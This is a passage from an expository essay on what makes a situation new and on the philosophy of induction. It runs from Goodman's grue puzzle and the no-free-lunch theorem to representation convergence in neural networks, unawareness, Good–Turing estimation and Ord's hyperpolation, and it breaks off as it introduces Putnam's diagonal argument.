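The bird doesn't know *w*. If widths of 2, 4 and 8 centimetres are equally likely, the probability is the average of the values for those three widths. That average is 71% for a worm that differs by one centimetre, 42% for two, 17% for four and 8% for six. With more general assumptions about the width, Shepard derived an exponential curve, in which each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by the same factor. This curve fits the results of many experiments with people and animals.

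Shepard's law uses psychological distance, which can differ from physical distance. In Thalmann and Schulz's example of musical pitch, people generalise more readily between notes an octave apart than one would expect from their difference in frequency alone.

This answers much of Goodman's complaint. Two worms are similar in the respect that matters to the bird if they share whatever makes worms edible. Their position relative to the Eiffel Tower is also a property, but it doesn't affect whether they are edible.

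The law doesn't explain how an agent finds the relevant respects. Thalmann and Schulz argue that people first form hypotheses about which features of a task are relevant, and that this can be very hard outside the laboratory. They mention the physician John Snow, who discovered that cholera outbreaks in London were linked to a particular well. Until then, someone who had drunk from a well for years would have had little reason to see the next glass as a new situation, even if the water had since become contaminated. People also find it hard to stop attending to a feature that used to matter. So an agent's sense of familiarity can be wrong, because the relevant respects depend on the actual consequences.

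### A definition with three parts

A usable definition of novelty has to mention what an agent has experienced, how finely someone distinguishes situations, and what the agent is trying to do. Let *R* be the record of past situations, and let *L*(*s*) be the description of a situation *s* at some level *L*. Then *s* is new relative to *R* and *L* if

*L*(*s*) ≠ *L*(*r*) for every *r* in *R*.

The purpose determines which levels of description are suitable. A suitable level separates situations that call for different predictions or actions, and ignores differences that don't matter to the purpose. Somebody must also be able to describe a situation at that level without already knowing the answer. Otherwise "a situation in which the usual method works" would count as a description, and any situation the agent could handle would automatically be familiar.

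"Matter in motion" is too coarse a description for nearly every purpose. It describes a wooden block in air and the same block in water identically, although the block falls in air and rises in water. The step 4 claim that nothing is ever new is true at this level of description. A description that gives the exact position of every molecule distinguishes the two cases, but it also distinguishes each of them from every earlier case, so at that level everything is new and no past experience applies.

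For measured quantities such as length or weight, it makes more sense to count two values as matching if the difference between them is too small to affect the result than to require an exact match. Novelty can then come in degrees, as shash42 proposed, with situations further from anything in the record counting as newer. An agent may still handle a new situation well. For example, someone who knows the formula for gravity can work out their weight on a planet that nobody has visited.

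### The Moon walk, a sentence and a virus

The Moon walk of July 1969 was new compared with everything people had done before, if the description includes the location. A historian listing firsts needs that level of description. But the climb down the ladder depended on the strength of gravity, the spacing of the rungs and the bulk of the suit. The rehearsals had closely matched all three, so the descent was hardly new to Armstrong.

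Hammering in the sampling tubes, however, was new to Aldrin. The relevant feature was how tightly packed the soil was at each depth, and nothing in his experience matched what he found. Whether it was also new to the Apollo 12 crew four months later depends on whose experience counts. None of them had hammered a tube into lunar soil, but they could read about Aldrin doing it.

Probably nobody has ever said the sentence "My dentist has posted forty-one umbrellas to the wrong lighthouse." With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. If only one in a million billion of them makes sense, that leaves 10²⁵ sentences. If 100 billion people had each spoken 100 million ten-word sentences and never repeated one another, they would have used only one in a million of those.

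The sentence is new as a whole, which would matter to someone searching for an exact quotation. For a listener trying to understand it, a better description is the individual words and how they combine, all of which an English speaker has met many times. Thalmann and Schulz cite an experiment in which seven-month-old infants recognised a pattern of syllables, with the first and third the same, even when they had not heard the syllables before. Describing the parts doesn't always work, though. A learner of English who knows every word of "he kicked the bucket" may still not realise that somebody has died.

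Finally, suppose a virus previously found only in bats infects a person. The virus is barely new for a laboratory that wants to read its genome, because the genome consists of the same few chemical units as those of other viruses and the usual machines can read it. The patient's immunity depends on the shape of the proteins on the virus's surface. If the patient has no antibodies that fit them, the virus is new in this respect, even if the rest of it closely resembles a common one. It is also new for someone trying to predict what proportion of patients will die, because no human cases have been recorded. After ten thousand well-documented infections, it would no longer be new for that purpose, even if the virus had not changed.

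## What shared laws guarantee to a learner

A defender of the shared-distribution argument can drop the claim about a single distribution and argue from the laws alone. The same laws hold everywhere, so experience of any part of the world should prepare an agent for the rest. The Moon walk seems to support this, since engineers could simulate lunar gravity for rehearsals on Earth.

Reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones is called *induction*, and philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies it.

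### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why anyone should expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing. Even if all the bread a person has eaten has nourished them, it doesn't follow logically that the next loaf will. The inference needs another premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers call the uniformity of nature. Hume argued that logic can't prove this premise, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience can't prove it either, because treating nature's past uniformity as evidence about the future already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

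Hume's question applies even to step 1 of the shared-distribution argument, which looks like the missing premise. The evidence for step 1 is good, but all of it comes from observed cases. Even if step 1 is true and every learner somehow knows it, a learner can know that the laws never change without knowing what they are.

### Grue

Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows that the same evidence can fit conflicting predictions equally well. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

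One objection is that "grue" mentions a date and laws of nature don't. Goodman replied that this depends on which words someone starts with. The word *bleen* means blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the word that mentions a date, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise".

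A physicist could answer that a spectrometer can identify green light without any information about the date. That is a good reason to prefer "green", but it comes from what people have learned about light and emeralds, not from the bare claim that nature is uniform.

Some rival rules don't involve dates, and the odd-looking one is sometimes right. Newton took momentum to be mass times velocity. In Einstein's theory, momentum is that product multiplied by a factor that depends on speed. For an airliner the factor differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, but at 90% of the speed of light it is about 2.3. In 1850 both formulas fitted every measurement of momentum, and both described a world with the same law everywhere, but the simpler one was wrong for fast particles.

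Goodman proposed preferring words that people have used successfully in earlier predictions, which he called *entrenched*. This describes how people choose between hypotheses, but it doesn't guarantee that they choose correctly, since Newton's formula was also thoroughly entrenched by 1850.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose someone has seen whether a particular block falls or rises when released in air and in oil, and wants to know what it will do in water. With two possible outcomes in each of three fluids, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. One learner guesses that the block will do in water whatever it did in oil, and another guesses the opposite.

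| Air | Oil | Water | Guess "same as in oil" | Guess "opposite of oil" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | falls | falls | right | wrong |
| falls | falls | rises | wrong | right |
| falls | rises | falls | wrong | right |
| falls | rises | rises | right | wrong |
| rises | falls | falls | right | wrong |
| rises | falls | rises | wrong | right |
| rises | rises | falls | wrong | right |
| rises | rises | rises | right | wrong |

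Each learner is right about water under four of the eight rules, and no other method does better. Whatever the block did in air and oil, exactly two rules fit, and they disagree about water. A learner has the same observations under both rules, so it has to make the same guess, which is right under only one of them. This is true for each of the four possible pairs of observations, so accuracy on water, averaged over all eight rules, is one half.

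David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published general versions of this result in the 1990s, and it became known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example about predicting whether breakfast will be tasty on each of three days. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of turning past breakfasts into predictions. Each of the 128 makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

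All eight rules have the block do the same thing every time someone releases it in the same fluid. A guarantee that the laws never change therefore doesn't rule out any of them, and the average accuracy stays at one half.

The average gives every rule equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has a good reason to do this. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it treats the outcome in water as the toss of a fair coin, unconnected with what happened in air or oil. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which they count as a precursor, has the same weakness because it gives equal weight to every class of objects. They do accept that any method that turns data into predictions must favour some rules over others. A method's *prior* is what it assumes, or is built to expect, before it has evidence about the case at hand.

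The law of buoyancy can supply a prior for the block. Oil is denser than air and water is denser than oil, so a block that rises in one of them must also rise in any denser one. That excludes four of the eight rules and leaves these:

- The block falls in all three fluids.
- It falls in air and oil, and rises in water.
- It falls in air, and rises in oil and water.
- It rises in all three.

If the block rose in oil, a learner who knows the law can be certain that it will rise in water. If it fell in both air and oil, the law doesn't determine what it will do in water. If the four rules the law allows are weighted equally, predicting the same result as in oil is right 75% of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 25% of the time. That advantage comes from knowing how density matters in this particular law. A learner who knew only that some unchanging law applied would still have all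 eight rules to consider.

### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the ranking of predictors

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Under the theorem, no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, so in his view intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He wrote that a human is specialised in the problem of being human, much as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus.

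Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts the theorem but denies that it tells us much about the actual universe, because real problems are not a random selection from all the logically possible ones. For example, a coin that has landed heads a million times in a row is more likely to land heads again than tails. He argues that people can function on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth for induction to keep working there. An electron's charge, for instance, is the same there as in earlier measurements. People would fail in a universe whose future had no compactly describable relation to its past, but the actual universe is not like that.

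He also argued that some predictors are more general than others, and illustrated this with sequences of coin tosses. The least general always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's *rule of succession* learns the bias instead. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and after *M* heads and *N* tails it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

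(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 73 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 74/102, or 72.5%. After 7 heads in 100 tosses, it gives 8/102, or 7.8%, while the fixed guess is still 73%. Laplace's rule is slightly less accurate than the fixed guess for the first coin but much more accurate for the second. But if heads and tails alternate perfectly, its estimate stays close to 50% forever, even though a person would soon notice the pattern.

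*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is at the top of the ranking. It gives every program that might be producing the sequence a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs whose output contradicts the observations and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, Solomonoff induction gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual result of each toss in turn, and any result to which it gave 50% or less at least halves the product. This can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, but it shows how general a predictor could be in principle.

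*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) supports Yudkowsky's side. It argues that real learning problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks favour the same kind of structure, so the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice. The theorem averages over all possible problems, and most of these have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of *n* bits can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most *n* − 10 bits.

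Chollet was right that no agent can do well on every logically possible problem. To show that there is no general intelligence in any useful sense, he would also have needed to show that the problems agents actually meet are about as varied as the logically possible ones, which the no free lunch theorem doesn't address. His later kaleidoscope hypothesis, that the world's variety comes from recombining a fairly small set of elements, is closer to Yudkowsky's position.

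Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that an orderly universe makes a particular new situation safe. A Solomonoff inductor might be given records of ten thousand wooden blocks released in air, followed by a thousand released in water, each marked only "fell" or "rose". "Always fell" is a very short program. A program that switches to "rose" after ten thousand releases has to be longer, because it must include that number. The inductor would therefore predict with near certainty that the first block in water would fall. It would recover quickly, and the mistake would count towards the limit on its total error. But the limit doesn't determine when mistakes will happen or how much harm they will do, and an agent in an unfamiliar place may not survive its first one.

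The "grue" problem arises here too, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" as a basic term, the program for green emeralds may be longer than the one for grue emeralds. Changing languages lengthens a program by at most the length of a translator between them. But if the translator takes 1,000 bits, the limit on mistakes rises from 100 to 1,100, which may be more than an agent can tolerate.

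### Locality, symmetry and low order

Yudkowsky's argument requires the universe to be orderly but doesn't depend on the kind of order. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look for specific kinds of order in physics. They begin by asking how neural networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers can learn useful rules for photographs with a million pixels. Writing down an arbitrary rule for labelling cases with just 260 yes-or-no features would take 2²⁶⁰ bits, or about 10⁷⁸, which is roughly the number of atoms in the universe.

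Their explanation is that the rules people care about are a tiny and unusual minority, and that physics is one reason for this. They describe three properties that are common in physical systems:

- *Low order*: the basic equations multiply only a few variables together at a time, typically between two and four.
- *Locality*: things directly affect only what is right next to them.
- *Symmetry*: the same relationships hold after a change such as a shift in place or time.

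A microphone records air pressure at *n* successive instants, and a learner wants to know how probable each possible recording is. If the logarithm of that probability involves products of at most two pressures, describing it takes (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 numbers (501,501 for a thousand instants). If only neighbouring instants are linked directly, and pressure is measured from its average, 2*n* numbers are enough (2,000 for a thousand instants). If the links are also the same at every instant, three numbers are enough.

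The last of these reductions comes from symmetry, the property closest to what step 1 claims. Symmetry without locality would still leave about a thousand numbers, because the link between two instants could depend in any way on the time between them, and without the limit to products of two pressures it would leave far more. Knowing that the laws are local and of low order as well as unchanging therefore helps a learner much more than knowing only that they are unchanging.

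Lin and colleagues point out that this simplicity can disappear when an observer sees only some of the variables. Discarding part of the data from a simple process usually leaves something complicated. Every agent is in that position because it has only a few senses or instruments and cannot observe most of the particles around it. Encryption is an extreme example. A computer that encrypts a message obeys the same physics as any other machine. But people design encryption to make the output look random to anyone without the key, so reading a million encrypted messages would not help an eavesdropper decipher the next one.

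Their argument also concerns what networks can represent and how many parts they need to do it. They set aside how quickly a network can find a good rule from examples. A network that can represent the law of buoyancy may still learn "blocks always fall".

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that facts about the world explain why neural networks generalise, but doubt that these are mainly facts about fundamental physics. They find it unclear why the simplicity of physical equations should help a network tell dogs from cats. They instead emphasise the statistics of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness except at the edges of objects, and the same mixture of smooth areas and edges appears at every scale. Networks trained by the usual method tend to learn functions that vary smoothly,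 which suits images.

Batterman and Woodward conclude that no single ranking of hypotheses, including one that puts the simplest first, will lead to good generalisation in every domain. They mention two kinds of evidence. A network that generalises well from photographs with real labels can also memorise photographs with random labels, but it then fails on new ones. The network has the same built-in preferences in both cases, so the difference must come from the data. Networks have also done worse than decision-tree methods on some tabular data, including in a 2022 survey by Vadim Borisov and colleagues. Neighbouring columns of a table needn't resemble each other as neighbouring pixels do.

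### Facts that license an induction

The philosopher John Norton reached a similar conclusion about science as a whole in his *material theory of induction*. One sample of pure silver is enough to predict the melting point of the next. The same form of inference fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Beeswax melts at around 63 °C and carnauba wax at around 83 °C. In Norton's view, the inference about silver is good because of a fact about chemical elements, and a universal rule of induction is neither needed nor available.

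The law of gravity and the Moon's mass and radius were enough to predict that Armstrong would weigh a sixth as much there as on Earth. People's expectations about lunar soil came partly from soils on Earth, which form under the influence of water, air and living things. The Moon has none of these, so experience of digging on Earth was a poor guide to the hard layer that Aldrin hit. Both the soil and Armstrong's weight obeyed laws that hold everywhere, but people knew the relevant facts in advance only for the weight.

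Chemists learned by induction that all pure silver is alike. On Norton's account, that induction required other facts, and those required others in turn. Norton argues that facts in different areas of science support one another, so they need no common foundation. Anyone who wants an answer to Hume will probably find this circular, but Norton's view does explain why scientists argue about the details of each case and rarely about whether nature is uniform.

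Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this local view to machine learning. Many standard methods need both data and a set of candidate rules that somebody has chosen. Given the candidates, theorists can prove that picking the rule with the fewest errors on the data is better than picking the one with the most. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that this proof always justifies the choice relative to the set of candidates, and that no set has an absolute justification. Aaronson and colleagues' guarantee about sparse rules is likewise relative to the features a learner starts with.

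The most useful form of the shared-distribution argument is that the laws of physics are themselves facts and justify inductions everywhere. This seems right, but a learner can use a law to make predictions only if it knows both the law and the relevant conditions.

### Do learners converge on one model of the world?

If one reality shapes everyone's data, learners that start out very different might still end up with similar models of it. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of the input, and treats inputs with similar lists as alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

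Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented photographs more similarly. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two matches in ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

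They also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world. A certain kind of learner represents two observations *a* and *b* so that their similarity equals, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together in time. The ratio is above 1 if they occur together more often than they would by chance. If each event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, and no two events share either, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions would then end up with the same similarities.

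This argument assumes that both learners draw on the same events with the same probabilities. That assumption is something like step 2, so the argument can't be used to derive step 2 from shared laws. If one learner saw only summers and the other read only about winters, snow and bare trees would appear together at different rates in their data, even though the same physical laws governed the weather. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that pictures and words carry different information. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

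Gröger, Wen and Brbić later questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Longer lists of numbers raise the scores, and so does searching more layers for the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs many times to see what scores chance would produce. The correction lowered the correlation between a widely used measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the score based on nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

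Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the collection. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for pictures and captions also held steady if the number of neighbours grew along with the collection, so the models do share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend when ranked by reasoning tests, although the trend partly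 continues on two older language tests.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Finding the ten nearest of 15 million items is a much finer test than finding the ten nearest of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction for searching many layers can remove a trend that remains at fixed layers. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

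Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that similarity scores between language models fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data statistics. Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of score is inflated in large networks, which may partly explain the figure for untrained models. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found more favourable evidence. Models built on different vision networks grew more alike as they learned to predict the same environment, within limits set by their architecture. But because they all learned from that environment, the result can't separate the effect of a shared world from that of shared experience.

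*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge on the underlying reality because it is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data, but finds no good argument for getting from that to a single underlying reality.

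Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined part of a network trained on photographs of objects to part of one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still worked well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. This suggests that the two networks had learned some of the same basic visual features, which would be useful in any new photograph with the same kinds of edges and textures.

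Agreement between models is weaker evidence about situations unlike any in their training data. If one model were trained on videos of wooden blocks released in air and another on written reports of the same releases, they could represent every release identically and both mispredict what a block released in water would do.

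## Situations outside an agent's hypotheses

An agent's *hypothesis space* is the set of possible accounts of the world that it can represent and weigh. A situation can fall outside that set while obeying the same laws as everything else, and the agent then has no earlier belief about it to correct. For example, someone who has only seen wooden blocks released in air can still wonder whether a block would rise in water, but not if they have never come across a liquid.

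### Not knowing the odds and not having the idea

A poker player has one chance in 649,740 of being dealt a royal flush, but the player knows that the hand exists and can work out how rare it is.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight argued that much of what people don't know is a matter of *uncertainty*, where nobody can measure the chances, rather than *risk*, where someone can. A baker who opens a shop in an unfamiliar town knows that it may fail, but may have no better reason to put the chance at 20% than at 60%. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes Milton Friedman's objection that the distinction isn't valid, because economists can treat people as if they had a number for "every conceivable event". If someone offered the baker enough bets on the shop, the baker's choices would reveal a number.

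Friedman's wording covers the bakery, where the baker can ask how other bakeries fared, but leaves out anything that nobody has conceived of. Lehman and colleagues also quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that nobody could discuss the probability of inventing the wheel before somebody had invented it. Nor could anyone have looked up how earlier wheels had fared. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, calls not having conceived of something *unawareness*, and distinguishes it from lacking information about that thing.

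Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" roughly to mean unknown unknowns, a usage that doesn't distinguish the bakery example from the wheel example. Kay and King overstate their case a little, because someone could have put a probability on "people will find an easier way to move heavy stones" without inventing anything. A broad description can cover things the agent has never thought of, though it does little to help the agent prepare for them.

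### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set out the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, imagined a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Suppose the chance that it is rotten is 10%, and that washing a saucer is as much trouble as losing 0.2 of an egg. Breaking the egg into the bowl loses 0.5 of an egg on average, because a rotten one would ruin the other five. Throwing it away loses 0.9 of an egg on average, so using the saucer is the best choice.

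The calculation uses only two states, "good" and "rotten", each covering countless detailed ways the world could be. Savage called such a simplified picture a *small world*. He thought it absurd to try to plan even a picnic by considering everything that could happen.

Farmers used to put china eggs in nests to encourage hens to lay. If the sixth egg is china, it is neither good nor rotten. A cook who knows about china eggs may have left out this possibility because they are so rare, and can easily add it. A cook who has never heard of them would list the same two states and do the same sums, without realising that anything was missing.

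Bayesian reasoning, the usual way to revise probabilities, redistributes probability among the possibilities that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It can't raise the probability of something that was never listed. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes this problem from observing something that one had judged impossible. A naturalist exploring new country might expect to see crows and then come across a giant panda. The naturalist had never assigned pandas any probability, not even zero, and may find them quite plausible afterwards.

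### Making room for a new possibility

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the odds among the old ones should stay the same. This rule is known as *reverse Bayesianism*. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning also preserves the odds among the remaining possibilities, but it applies when possibilities are ruled out rather than added.

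Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that flu caused a patient's fever, a 30% chance that food poisoning did and a 10% chance that malaria did. The doctor then reads about a newly discovered virus and decides it has a 20% chance of being the cause. Under the rule, the old possibilities share the other 80% in the same proportions as before, so flu gets 48%, food poisoning 24% and malaria 8%.

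Philosophers including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have questioned whether the old odds should always stay the same. The doctor may have estimated the chance of flu from earlier patients, some of whom had the new virus without anyone knowing. In that case, the virus's 20% should come entirely from the probability assigned to flu.

| Cause of the fever | Before | Old odds kept | Virus had passed for flu |
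|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Food poisoning | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Malaria | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| New virus | not considered | 20% | 20% |

A defender of the rule can answer that the doctor's 60% was really for "an illness that looks like flu". That possibility now has two parts, but its probability is still 60%, twice that of food poisoning. This saves the rule, but the doctor can apply it only after working out what the old category covered. The rule also doesn't supply the 20%.

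### Estimating what has not turned up yet

An agent can estimate how often it will meet new kinds of thing without knowing what they are. Alan Turing devised a method for this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Rarity of Singletons Matters &amp; Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

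number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations.

Suppose a naturalist has caught and identified 1,000 moths, and 40 species turned up only once. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is then about 40/1,000, or 4%.

To see why, suppose the naturalist picks one of the 1,000 moths at random and looks for its species among the other 999. Exactly 40 of the moths have no match, so the chosen moth has a 4% chance of being the only one of its species. If the order in which moths arrive makes no difference, comparing the next moth with the 1,000 already caught is nearly the same as comparing the chosen moth with the other 999, so the next moth has about a 4% chance of belonging to a new species.

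The answer depends on how finely kinds are defined. The estimate is 100% if every individual moth counts as its own kind, because all 1,000 kinds were then seen once, and zero if "moth" is the only kind. Both answers are correct, and they match the extreme views that every situation is new and that none is.

Good and George Toulmin extended the method to larger samples. If the naturalist collects *t* times as many moths again, the expected number of new species is

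*a*₁*t* − *a*₂*t*² + *a*₃*t*³ − …,

where *a*₁ is the number of species seen once so far, *a*₂ the number seen twice, and so on. With 40 species seen once, 15 seen twice and 6 seen three times, another 100 moths should include about 4 − 0.15 + 0.006, or 3.9, new species. For another 10,000 moths, the same terms are 400, −1,500 and 6,000, and the sum can swing wildly. As *Rarity of Singletons Matters &amp; Supplementary Materials* reports, the formula works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that.

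These estimates also assume that later observations come from the same source as earlier ones. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) states the usual version of this assumption, that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A naturalist who caught the 1,000 moths in June can't apply the 4% estimate to November, when different species are flying.

Even with stable sampling, the estimate can be close in percentage points but badly wrong as a ratio. If every species in the sample turned up at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, whether the true chance that the next observation is a new species is one in ten thousand or one in a billion. That difference could matter greatly if the unseen kind is a disaster. More data doesn't always solve this. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no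 method can reliably estimate the unseen share with small proportional error for every possible distribution.

### Beliefs about things without names

In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested adding one more category, "new species not yet observed", to the kinds already known. Zabell explains the resulting rule with an urn that contains a coloured ball for each known kind and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with an extra ball of the same colour. If the ball drawn is black, the extra ball is instead a new colour, which stands for the discovery of a new kind.

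If the urn started with *t* coloured balls, it contains *N* + *t* + 1 balls after *N* draws. Only one is black, so the chance of a new kind is 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). For someone who began with three known kinds and has made 96 observations, that is 1%. A known kind that has turned up nine times has ten balls in the urn, so the chance of drawing it next is 10%.

De Morgan's rule gives the same 1% whether the 96 observations included no new kinds or fifty. A later rule, which Schipper describes, takes the number of discoveries into account. After *T* observations of *k* different kinds, starting from no known kinds, the chance of another new kind is

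(*αk* + *θ*) ÷ (*T* + *θ*).

Here *θ* reflects how strongly the agent expected new things at the start, and *α* reflects how much each discovery raises the expectation of more. If *α* is 0.5 and *θ* is 1, an agent that has met 20 kinds in 1,000 observations should expect the next observation to be a new kind with a probability of 1.1%. If it has met 200 kinds, the probability is 10.1%. If *α* were 0, the probability would be 0.1% in both cases, as it is under De Morgan's rule.

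This is possible because beliefs can be about patterns of repetition instead of named things. Before entering a forest, a naturalist can have a view on whether the third animal will be the same kind as the first, whatever the first is. Zabell adapts exchangeability to such patterns. For example, if two of the first three animals are one kind and one is another, the odd one out is equally likely to come first, second or third.

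Schipper shows that beliefs with this symmetry don't have to satisfy reverse Bayesianism, but that the two rules above do. Under the later rule, a known kind seen *n* times has probability (*n* − *α*)/(*T* + *θ*). Discovering a new kind increases *T* but leaves *n* unchanged for every known kind, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. The rule also gives the probability that a new kind will appear next, which reverse Bayesianism doesn't, though somebody has to choose *α* and *θ*.

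An agent can have a good estimate of how often new kinds appear without knowing what they will be like. The naturalist who expects 4% of moths to be new species can't tell from that number whether any of their caterpillars sting.

### Leaving the line

New moths mostly differ from familiar ones in ways a naturalist has already seen moths vary, such as size and colour. Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) considers cases that differ from earlier examples in a respect that was the same in all the examples.

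Suppose someone has released wooden blocks in air, with densities between 400 and 800 kg/m³. On a graph of block density against fluid density, all the releases lie on a straight line, because the fluid's density was always 1.2 kg/m³. Predicting what a block of 600 kg/m³ will do in air is *interpolation*, since it lies between the examples. Predicting what a block of 1,500 kg/m³ will do in air is *extrapolation*, since it lies further along the same line. Predicting what a block will do in water means leaving the line, which Ord calls *hyperpolation*.

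It may seem impossible to learn anything about a direction in which nothing has varied, but Ord gives examples where people can. One is a wavy curve with the formula

*f*(*x*) = cos √(*x*² + 400).

The seemingly arbitrary number 400 is 20². Replacing the 20 with a second variable, *y*, gives cos √(*x*² + *y*²), the formula for a circular ripple. The original curve is a slice through that ripple, 20 units from its centre. The ripple formula gives a predicted height of 1 at the centre. Assuming instead that the curve continues unchanged in the *y* direction would give cos 20, or about 0.41.

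Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, including a mirror-image ripple on the other side of the slice. Ord conjectures that, apart from that ambiguity, the ripple is the best answer because the whole surface has a simpler formula than the slice. Someone who sees a lamp's curved patch of light on a wall can work out the full cone of light in the same way. When there is no simpler whole to find, people have to rely more on prior knowledge. Anyone asked what happened just after an autumn photograph was taken will guess that the leaves fell to the ground, although the photograph also fits the leaves rising back onto the tree.

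For the blocks, a preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer. If the records contain only "fell", nothing in them resembles the unusual number 400, and the simplest extension is that blocks fall in every fluid. The learner with a sensitive balance has examples slightly off the line, so predicting what happens in water is instead a very long extrapolation from them.

Ord also allows for a dimension missing from the learner's description, but only if that variable was constant throughout the examples. Otherwise, an apparent effect of the recorded variables might really be due to the missing one. The learner would also have to think of adding the dimension, which an unaware agent can't do until something prompts it.

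### A sequence that defeats a predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no agent using a method a computer could carry out can avoid the problem by starting with a hypothesis space so large that nothing falls outside it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, known as a *diagonal argument*.

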